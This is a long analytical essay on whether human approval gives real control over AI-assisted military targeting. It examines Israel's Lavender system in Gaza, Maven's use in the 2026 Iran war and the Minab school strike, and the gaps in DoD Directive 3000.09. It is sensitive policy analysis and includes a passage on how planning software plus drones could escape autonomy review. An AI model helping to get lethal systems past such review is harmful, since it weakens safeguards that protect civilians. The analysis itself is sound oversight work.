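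| Officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | One anonymous officer, via SiliconANGLE | Commanders assess each strike individually, with no fixed allowance |
| The military dropped its daily limit on the total number of civilians at risk | The New York Times, via AAP | It changed its rules of engagement but acted lawfully |

The frequently repeated 10 percent error rate for Lavender is uncertain because it can only come from comparing the system's results with someone's judgment about who was a militant, and that judgment could also be wrong. If the officer described the 20-second check accurately, it would have caught a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian.

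The claim about permitted deaths has better support. Israel Hayom (2024) recounts a New York Times report that the military had raised its limit from between zero and five civilians per strike to 20, and that commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that could endanger more than 100. AAP adds that the military tightened its rules from November 2023, halving the limit for low-level targets. The Forward reported that the military confirmed to the Times that its rules had changed, but insisted that its methods were lawful.

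The documentary *NAZA*, by Rachel Szor and Abraham, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The film presents testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that they describe each potential strike as having a set number of civilian deaths the military would accept.

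The IDF spokesperson first responded that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. In a detailed rebuttal in October, summarized in i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the military argued that the witnesses had seen preliminary estimates and not the final ones commanders used. It also denied that binding directives had ever given "automatic authorization" for strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026).

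This denial is compatible with The New York Times' account, because an officer may have authority to approve strikes that endanger up to 20 civilians and still have to assess each one. How much the assessment mattered depends on how often officers rejected strikes below the limit, and neither side has published that figure.

The accounts of Lavender are harder to reconcile. In its 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but The Washington Post's sources described such a system. In *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* (2024), Human Rights Watch concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and The Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It acknowledged that it could not document when and where the military used the tools or how much other intelligence the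 military used alongside them.

Both sides accept that the tools exist, that people approve strikes, and that the military estimates civilian harm beforehand. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the military did not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, the more important disagreement is about the limits on civilian harm and the reliability of the estimates.

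### A thousand acceptable approvals

If officers approve 1,000 targets from a system with a 10 percent error rate, and their review catches none of the mistakes, they should expect about 100 errors. Each approval looks acceptable on its own because the target is 90 percent likely to be correct, and nobody has to decide whether 100 mistaken strikes are acceptable.

The pace of attacks in Gaza made such totals possible within days. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that, by November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days. That is about 430 a day, although many were probably not people marked by Lavender. Ben Daniel argues that once there are thousands of attacks, examining them one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result. His commentary also accuses Israel of genocide, which the military denies,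 but this argument doesn't depend on that accusation.

If the error rate is 10 percent and errors are independent, 1,000 approvals will almost always produce between 70 and 130 mistakes. Shared faults make the number much less predictable. Suppose the error rate is normally 5 percent but rises to 55 percent in one period out of ten. The average is still 10 percent, but 1,000 approvals made during a bad period will produce about 550 mistakes.

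In peacetime, frequently changing addresses might be a weak sign that somebody is hiding. During a mass evacuation, hundreds of thousands of civilians change addresses, and a model that still treats moving as suspicious will raise many of their scores at once. No published evidence shows whether this happened with Lavender or whether its designers adjusted for it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

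The error rate also leaves out most of the risk to civilians. Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked marked people at home, with help from a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?". If five relatives are home during each of 1,000 strikes, the strikes endanger 5,000 relatives. Of these, 4,500 live with someone the software identified correctly, so even a perfect version of Lavender would not protect those 4,500. The IDF rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

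### Estimates of who was inside

The military often relied on phone data to estimate how many civilians were in a building, according to The New York Times' investigation. Just Security reports that the military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. An automatic system compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as the rest of the neighborhood.

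Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war, and phone activity in its sector has fallen by 75 percent. The method predicts that 10 people remain. If half the residents have stayed but half of those have no power for their phones, 20 people are inside. The same power cut will halve the estimate for every other building in the sector. An officer comparing several proposed strikes there would find the estimates consistent, which might make them look more reliable.

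The method can also be accurate for a neighborhood but wrong for each house. For example, if three families have left their homes and moved in with a fourth, the estimate will be too high for three buildings and far too low for the one where all four families are sleeping.

The IDF says it used a variety of methods and tried to make each assessment as accurate as possible, so its final estimates may have been better than the phone data suggested. Testing this would require both the final estimate and the death toll for each strike. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Those deaths could reflect bad estimates or accurate ones that commanders accepted.

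The New York Times found that the military routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. In the October rebuttal, the military said it did assess the results, and that this had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Both claims could be true, since hundreds of incidents are a small share of many thousands of strikes. To measure calibration, the military would need to investigate strikes picked at random, including those that seemed to go well, rather than only incidents that had already attracted attention.

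American practice has had the same weakness. In August 2021, US officers expected a drone strike on a car in Kabul to kill no civilians. The Pentagon later acknowledged that it had killed 10, including seven children, and that the driver was an aid worker. *The Uncounted* (2017), an on-the-ground investigation in northern Iraq by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, found that one in five of the US-led coalition's strikes in its sample had killed a civilian. That is about 31 times the rate implied by the coalition's own figures for Iraq, which was about one in 157. The sample came from areas with heavy fighting, so its rate may not apply to the whole campaign.

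Khan and Gopal compared deaths with the coalition's later counts, not its forecasts. Those counts still matter for calibration, because a military that misses most civilian deaths afterwards will conclude that its forecasts were good. Software trained on those records would also learn to underestimate civilian deaths.

### Who accepted the risk

The military says that an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after others have estimated the harm. In the six decision steps, senior leaders set the task and released the forces, software helped analysts generate options, people and statistical models estimated the risk, and a commander chose. Public accounts give much less detail about who could stop a strike already under way.

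The commander who approved a strike accepted the risk in a formal sense, because he had the authority to refuse and was legally responsible. But if he saw only a name, a location and an estimate of 10 civilians, he could not judge how often such estimates were wrong. The military complained that the film's witnesses saw only an early stage of the process, but the commander, who saw only the later stages, might not know how thoroughly an analyst had checked the name.

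If the military used a threshold, as Woodcock and Rehak describe, the person who set it made a larger decision. Suppose a threshold of 80 marks 10,000 people, of whom 500 are civilians, and lowering it to 60 adds 20,000 people, of whom 2,500 are civilians. The overall error rate rises from 5 percent to 10 percent, but the rate among the new names is 12.5 percent. Whoever lowered the threshold would have accepted 2,500 additional misidentifications. The officers who reviewed those names one by one would not have made that choice, and might not have known about it.

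The people who built the model probably understood its weaknesses best, since they chose the data and should have known whether a score represented a probability. They normally had no authority over strikes and could not accept a risk on a commander's behalf, but they had a duty to tell him what the score meant. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists brittleness, biased training data and false positives among the problems of software that recommends targets. A commander can take these into account only if someone explains how they affect the system he is using.

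Responsibility for the total therefore belongs mainly with the senior commanders who set the thresholds, the limits on civilian harm and the pace of strikes. This excuses neither an officer who approved a strike after 20 seconds nor senior commanders who never asked for the total. Pigeau and McCann warned about people who have authority without responsibility, and their warning fits a policy-maker who changes one setting and leaves hundreds of other people to sign the approvals.

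The IDF argues that commanders must judge whether civilian harm is proportionate using the information they have before a strike, not the strike's results. That is fair for a single strike, but in a long campaign the results of the first hundred strikes are part of the information available before the next one. If those strikes killed twice as many civilians as the estimates predicted, a commander who keeps using the same estimates is ignoring evidence that he has or that someone could have collected.

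### The comparison with people

Defenders of such software can rightly reply that human estimates are poor too, as the Kabul strike shows. A commander who rejects a machine's estimate could be left with a worse one. Tired analysts can overlook evidence, and people who have spent months hunting an enemy may see that enemy everywhere. The IDF says its tools reduce errors by giving analysts more up-to-date information. And once somebody discovers that a statistical model is undercounting people, one change can correct all its future estimates.

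But supporting that reply would require a comparison of people and software on similar targets, checked against what actually happened, and nobody has published one for Gaza. Even a favorable result would not settle how many strikes to approve. As with the Air Force's planning tools, higher volume can outweigh better accuracy. Software that produces 1,000 targets with a 10 percent error rate makes 100 mistakes, while analysts who produce 100 targets with a 15 percent error rate make 15.

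A limit on accumulated risk, like the daily one that The New York Times says the Israeli military dropped, forces a commander to choose between strikes. Under a daily limit of 100 civilians at risk, she could approve only five strikes that each endangered 20, and would have to decide which were worth it. A limit that applied only to each strike would let her approve all of them. A mosaic control system could easily keep the running total, since it already tracks every task. But the total would still depend on the estimates. If they missed half the people inside the buildings, a limit of 100 would allow strikes that endangered 200.

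## Human approval of AI-assisted strikes in the 2026 war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System handles more of the tasks that Clark and colleagues assigned to their control software than the Israeli tools did. Besides suggesting targets, it picks units to strike them and drafts plans. American forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Those forces included destroyers firing cruise missiles, and their commanders shared a network that reached back to Washington, so they were not a mosaic.

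### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. At the time, analysts often watched such video for 16 hours a day, looking for small signs of a threat, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, submitted to a House subcommittee in May (Stanley, 2026). Google, an early technology partner, left the project in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

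Palantir's Maven Smart System has expanded well beyond searching video. In March, Stanley described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. Stanley's written testimony adds that hundreds of people, from operators in the field to the president, can use the system at once and work through the same steps on a decision.

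These official descriptions of what the software does are specific enough to accept, but how well it does each job is less clear. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate was only 30 percent in snowfall. The current version is probably much better, but Stanley's written testimony contains no accuracy figures for it.

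By 2026 the military had also connected Maven to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Anthropic's software, paired with Maven, to plan thousands of bombings in Iran. In June, according to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated in a sworn declaration that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

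"Contributed to workflows" might mean that Grok summarized intelligence reports, searched them or drafted part of a plan. The declaration is therefore good evidence that the military used Grok, but not that Grok chose any targets.

### Thirteen thousand targets

Stanley testified that the time needed to synchronize targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. In the same statement, he said that Maven and a second data system had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". According to a Bloomberg investigation cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), work on lists of proposed targets took hours in earlier conflicts and now takes minutes.

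All three could be right. Getting several headquarters to agree on a schedule of strikes takes much longer than finding a tank in a photograph. But Stanley didn't say where either of his measurements started and stopped, and neither figure shows how long a person spent deciding whether to approve a strike.

In his oral testimony, transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, Stanley said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The Israeli military reportedly had a higher rate in the first weeks of the Gaza war, about 430 a day. The US campaign in Iran began faster than its 38-day average. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven.

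Even at a rate of one target every four minutes, each approval could have taken longer than four minutes, because many people could review targets at the same time and could have started long before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post, says officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. A commander can therefore fire on the first day at a target that analysts studied without hurry two years earlier, but the danger is that the target has changed since then.

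### What officials have said about approval

Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop when the military decides to use a weapon. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said Congress did not have a detailed enough view to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, adding that he was busy and "not looking for detail like that."

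Wittman may well be right. The Pentagon has said it does not want to eliminate human oversight of attacks, although it refused to let Anthropic set conditions on how the military used the company's software. (Anthropic had objected to fully automated attacks and domestic mass surveillance.) But Rogers, who heads the committee that oversees the military, couldn't confirm Wittman's assurance. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would push for classified briefings.

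None of these statements covers the rank of the people who approved strikes, how long they took, what information they saw or how many proposals they rejected. The number of rejections would be particularly useful. If reviewers turned down 50 of the first 1,000 targets, Congress could ask what problems they had noticed and whether they had missed similar ones elsewhere. If they turned down none, either the proposed targets were exceptionally good or the review was screening out very few bad ones. The Pentagon did not respond when NOTUS asked how it had used AI in the strikes. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

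Across the six decision steps, political leaders and commanders set the tasks and released the forces. Maven and its users generated the options. Analysts, commanders and probably software estimated the results, and according to Wittman, a person chose among the options. Much less is public about who could stop a strike after launch.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy beside it. News of the war had just reached the school, and teachers were sending the children home. Many parents said the strike came within about half an hour of the first notice that the school was closing. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile, the staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and the principal called parents to fetch them. The second missile hit that area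 too.

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, collected these accounts and identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission arrived at the same two figures. In April the local prosecutor gave a total of 156, reduced from 168, which included the unborn child of one of the women killed. Some early reports gave higher tolls, such as at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

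President Donald Trump said on March 7, without giving evidence, that Iran had struck the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. The United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in an adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

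By March 11, American investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The military then opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators planned to interview everyone involved, including planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

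Later reports suggest that several people could have prevented the strike. The school site had once been part of the military compound, and the records still labeled it an IRGC facility. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, the target database had flaws, and the move to a replacement database was delayed. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had its own website and had been online for years. In July, Just Security cited reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike.

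If these reports are accurate, the Minab strike was more like the Vincennes case than the Tornado case, because the people who prepared and approved it could have found the correct information in a note, on a public website and perhaps in a colleague's warning. Human approval could have saved the school, but only if someone had checked the record or listened to any warning.

The Pentagon has been slow to publish what it knows. A CNN report carried by the California television station KEYT said the findings reached CENTCOM in April. An official said the delay since then was due to a further review, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school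 had been hit. According to a June summary by Airwars, the administration's public position was that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an IRGC base.

On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) covered a reported plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had announced no release date. By then, the UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

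### Whether AI had a part in it

By late October, no public official finding had established that AI caused or contributed to the school strike. CENTCOM declined to comment on the question in March, citing the investigation. The same month, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said people were at fault.

Bloomberg's investigation, as EconoTimes summarizes it, contains the most specific claims. People involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack on the first day and that some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and changes to the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

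Semafor's and Bloomberg's sources may not disagree much. People left the wrong label in the records, and software can recommend a site because of a wrong label without making another mistake. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed the error on. Even so, the school might have been hit without Maven, because officers compiling a list by hand from the same records could have included it too. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015, before Project Maven existed.

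To show that Maven made a difference, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as that an officer approved the site because Maven had recommended it, or that a slower process would have left time for someone to read the note. The claim about excessive confidence gives some support to the first possibility. But it comes from anonymous sources and, in EconoTimes' summary, concerns Maven's recommendations in general rather than a named reviewer's decision about this school.

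David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on October 23 that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final call. That leaves the more important questions open, because a person can make that call without knowing that the target's label is years out of date.

### The hearing of September 16

Witnesses similarly warned Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to be the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body co-chaired by a Democrat and a Republican. The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative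 Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

The witnesses on that list could question whether approval amounted to control, but none represented the Pentagon, so no serving official was there to explain how approvals had worked in Iran. Such an official would need to explain how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs for the review to work as a safeguard, an issue Just Security had already raised. The publication doubts that a person who approves only the software's final output, without examining the data and assumptions behind it, has meaningful control.

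That standard is demanding. Commanders have never checked every photograph behind a target themselves, and they would approve very few strikes if they tried. They rely on other people to check, but with shared software, each person may assume that somebody else did. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each have a 50 percent chance of noticing that a label is out of date. If they investigate independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. If the lawyer and the commander only read the analyst's entry on a shared display, they will miss it whenever the analyst does, which is half the time, and the system will record the same three approvals as if they had each investigated.

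Several senators have responded with bills on human control of military AI. Most protect the authority to approve or intervene but do not specify the conditions a reviewer needs.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The Minab strike alone can't show whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly on November 18, 2026, examines a longer record in Somalia, comparing the periods before and after AI targeting arrived there. Maven's developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The system arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Civilian harm increased after AI targeting arrived, and the analysis found no evidence that Maven had reduced it or made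 targeting more accurate.

This comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase. Maven reached Iraq and Syria the same month as Somalia, and the number of strikes its algorithms assisted there remains classified. Without a list of Maven-assisted strikes in Somalia, nobody can tell which strikes in that country used it. The first Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived.

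Total civilian deaths can also rise while each strike kills fewer civilians. A force that triples its strikes and kills a third fewer civilians in each one will kill twice as many overall. Maven might therefore have contributed to the increase in deaths by speeding up planning and making more strikes possible, even if it identified targets better than people had.

The analysis is more useful as a test of the opposite claim, that Maven made strikes safer. If it had made strikes in Somalia much safer and nothing else had changed, civilian harm should have fallen. It didn't, so anyone who says the software protected civilians there needs to explain what offset the improvement. The Pentagon could settle much of the question by releasing the number of civilians killed per strike, with and without Maven, for similar targets.

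Shabibi also describes a case in Syria where Maven's part is clearer. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two people and injured a third, Barakat, who lost an arm. He said that he and his two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

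Maven correctly detected a vehicle but had not established who was inside. The commander had to judge that during a raid, while most surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound. By this account, a person decided to attack, but would not have faced that decision if Maven had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did.

### The case for better judgment

Defense officials argue that tools like Maven give people a better basis for their decisions. Stanley says that tired analysts used to search video by hand while switching between eight unconnected screens. He argues that software can sift large amounts of data faster and often more accurately, and that Maven's engineers worked alongside its users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI offers an advantage in "targeting cycles" and many other areas (Lee, 2026, *As US military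 goes full speed ahead on AI*).

The argument about screens is good, because an officer who can see the latest image, the source of a report and the nearest hospital in one place can check more in five minutes than one who has to request each from a different office. Ukrainian officers benefit from Delta in much this way. But Stanley's main evidence is that US forces struck 13,000 targets, which shows how much Maven helped them do but not how many of those targets were the right ones, or whether people using it rejected more of the wrong ones.

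In September, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reported that CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures since the Minab strike and had also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

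This seems a much better use of speed than producing more targets, because it gives the reviewer a reason to doubt a record. It might also add little work. Suppose that 13 of 13,000 target records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and that the software catches 12 of them but also flags 2 percent of the correct records. Reviewers would have to investigate about 272 sites, nearly all of them false alarms. Over 38 days that is about seven a day, few enough for someone to examine each carefully.

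A flag helps only if it can delay a strike. If commanders bypassed warnings before Minab, they could have dismissed a software warning just as easily, and perhaps more easily if 260 of the 272 flags turned out to be false. The check would be much stronger if the system held a flagged target until a named officer recorded why it was still valid. That would slow a small share of the strikes and give investigators an answer to the question that Rogers could not answer about the strikes in Iran.

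## What US Directive 3000.09 requires of human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgment in the use of force is DoD Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. DARPA outlined mosaic warfare five years later. The directive governs weapons, especially those that can pick their own targets. It may not cover software that chooses units, drafts plans or recommends targets, and those tasks make up most of the machine's work in the mosaic proposal.

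The latest public version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### Who selects the target

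The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so Patriot in automatic mode fits the definition.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target.

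The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks, such as "the column on the coast road", would count as a specific group, but a model of tank would not. An officer who approves attacks on "any tank of that model" has therefore left target selection to the weapon.

The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". This fits a gunner or a drone pilot better than a mosaic commander, who approves a plan on a screen and may never operate the drone that carries it out. The directive's passages on judgment usually mention commanders and operators together, but its definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons mention only operators. The text doesn't settle whether a commander who picks a target counts as the operator, though it would be natural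 to treat her as one.

### What "appropriate" means

The directive's central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate", though several of its other requirements partly clarify what it means.

A weapon must complete its attack within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must also train operators and commanders in the system's limitations under realistic conditions, which the Army had failed to do with Patriot before 2003.

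None of these requirements sets a minimum time for a decision, a maximum number of targets per person, or a list of what the person must see. The central rule also concerns what a weapon's design allows. Suppose two commanders use the same well-designed drone, and one approves six targets an hour while the other approves 180. The design allows both to exercise judgment, but the second has only 20 seconds for each target. Officials who review the drone have to consider how the military expects to plan and carry out attacks with it, so they could raise the problem of pace. But they review it before the war, when nobody knows how many targets the commander will have to handle.

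### Senior review and its exemptions

New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check test plans and later test results, whether the weapon is legal, and whether its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can require a new review.

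The policy doesn't ban any category of weapon, though the senior review can stop a particular one. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the requirement for appropriate human judgment still applies.

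The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Autonomous weapons that people supervise while they defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against urgent or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Autonomous weapons that people supervise while they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking materiel.
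- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

Automatic air defense normally comes under the second exemption. The last one would probably cover the island captain's standing order to jam radars.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be the most important for a mosaic force, which would have many of them. Unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it isn't limited to local defense that intercepts an attack. If an armed drone destroyed a radar that was guiding missiles toward the captain's boats, somebody could argue that it was defending the boats and didn't need a senior review. The drafters probably had something narrower in mind, such as a boat shooting down an incoming drone.

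Exempt weapons still have to meet the standard of human judgment and go through testing and legal review, but the three senior officials don't have to examine them.

### Where the directive meets the six steps

The directive mainly covers target selection and what the weapon does afterward. It has much less effect on the earlier steps, where mosaic software would mostly be used.

| Step | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
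|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Weapons must act in line with the commander's and operator's intentions | Whether software may propose or refine the task |
| Release the forces | People who authorize a weapon's use must take appropriate care and keep to its approved uses | Who or what picks the units |
| Generate options | Software within a weapon system must pass tests and have understandable controls | Whether separate planning software must meet the same requirements |
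| Estimate results and risk | Senior reviewers check that a weapon's design accounts for risks to non-targets | Whether separate software estimates the risks of a plan accurately |
| Choose | An operator selects the target, or the weapon counts as autonomous | How long the person has, and what alternatives she sees |
| Adjust or stop | A weapon that can't stay within its limits must break off or get operator input | Whether a person must watch every attack, and who approves a change of weapon |

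Separate planning software may fall outside the policy because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which has traditionally defined the term as one or more weapons with the equipment, people and services they need. A computer that aims one battery's missiles is clearly part of a weapon system, but Maven is much harder to classify because it serves many different weapons.

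If Maven is not part of a weapon system, the directive's requirements for testing and understandable controls don't apply to it. If a person approves every target, the weapons Maven recommends are semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. Software could then draft the plan, estimate the danger to civilians and leave out alternatives, and the directive wouldn't require anyone to review that software. The law of war and other Pentagon rules would still apply.

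CSIS wants to close this gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Its definition would include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike them. This would bring much of the mosaic control system under the policy, but someone would have to decide where a kill chain ends. A weather forecast can affect which missile a planner picks, and few people would call the forecasting model a weapon. A reasonable test might be whether the software recommends or decides what to hit, when, or with which weapon.

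### Three ways to approve one strike

To test the definitions, suppose the captain wants to destroy the enemy's missile truck and has two armed drones, one small and one large.

In the simplest version, she looks at an image of the truck, approves it as the target and assigns the small drone to attack it. She has selected an individual target, so the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. This remains true if software found the truck among 40 vehicles and recommended it. The directive requires the operator to keep control over "the decision to select individual targets", and clicking on a recommendation probably satisfies that. It is unclear whether she must know anything about the other 39 vehicles or spend more than two seconds on the truck.

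In another version, the captain approves the truck as the target but lets software choose the drone. The software sends the small drone, then replaces it with the large one when the first drone's battery runs low. Such a swap would be ordinary in a mosaic force. The strike probably remains semi-autonomous, because each drone may attack only the target she approved, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not specify who must pick the weapon.

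The replacement can change the risk the captain accepted. Suppose the small drone has a 1 percent chance of killing a villager and the large one, with its bigger warhead, has an 8 percent chance. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond the commander's intent, and the directive requires weapons to stay within limits that match her intentions. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the software needs her approval again before it sends the large drone. But if the software isn't part of a weapon system, those requirements apply only to the drone, which may carry no record of the risk she accepted.

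The delay also gives the truck time to move. If the small drone would have arrived in two minutes and the large one takes 20, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could go about 13 kilometers before the drone arrives instead of 1.3, and the large drone has to find it again. If there are two similar trucks on the road by then, the drone's software has to determine which one the captain approved, and the strike starts to look autonomous. She could deal with both problems by approving the target for only a few minutes and listing the weapons her approval covers, but the directive doesn't require her to do either.

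In the third version, she approves only a task and an area: destroy any missile truck in this valley before four in the morning. "Missile truck" describes a type of target, not a specific group, so the drone selects the target and counts as autonomous. The directive allows this after a senior review, or without one if an exemption applies. It also requires limits on time and area, and setting them can involve real judgment. If the valley has one road and no houses, the captain may exercise more judgment by studying it for an hour than by clicking on 30 trucks one at a time. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration, so it's unclear whether a whole province for a week would also be acceptable.

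The policy doesn't allow a drone approved only for semi-autonomous use to do this without further approval. But planning software could produce the same result without any change to the drone. Suppose the drone attacks only when it receives the coordinates of a selected target, which a person normally sends. If software starts choosing trucks in the valley and sending the coordinates itself, the drone and the software together select and attack targets with no person involved. That combination is an autonomous weapon that needs review, but officials might not recognize this if they examined the semi-autonomous drone and the software separately.

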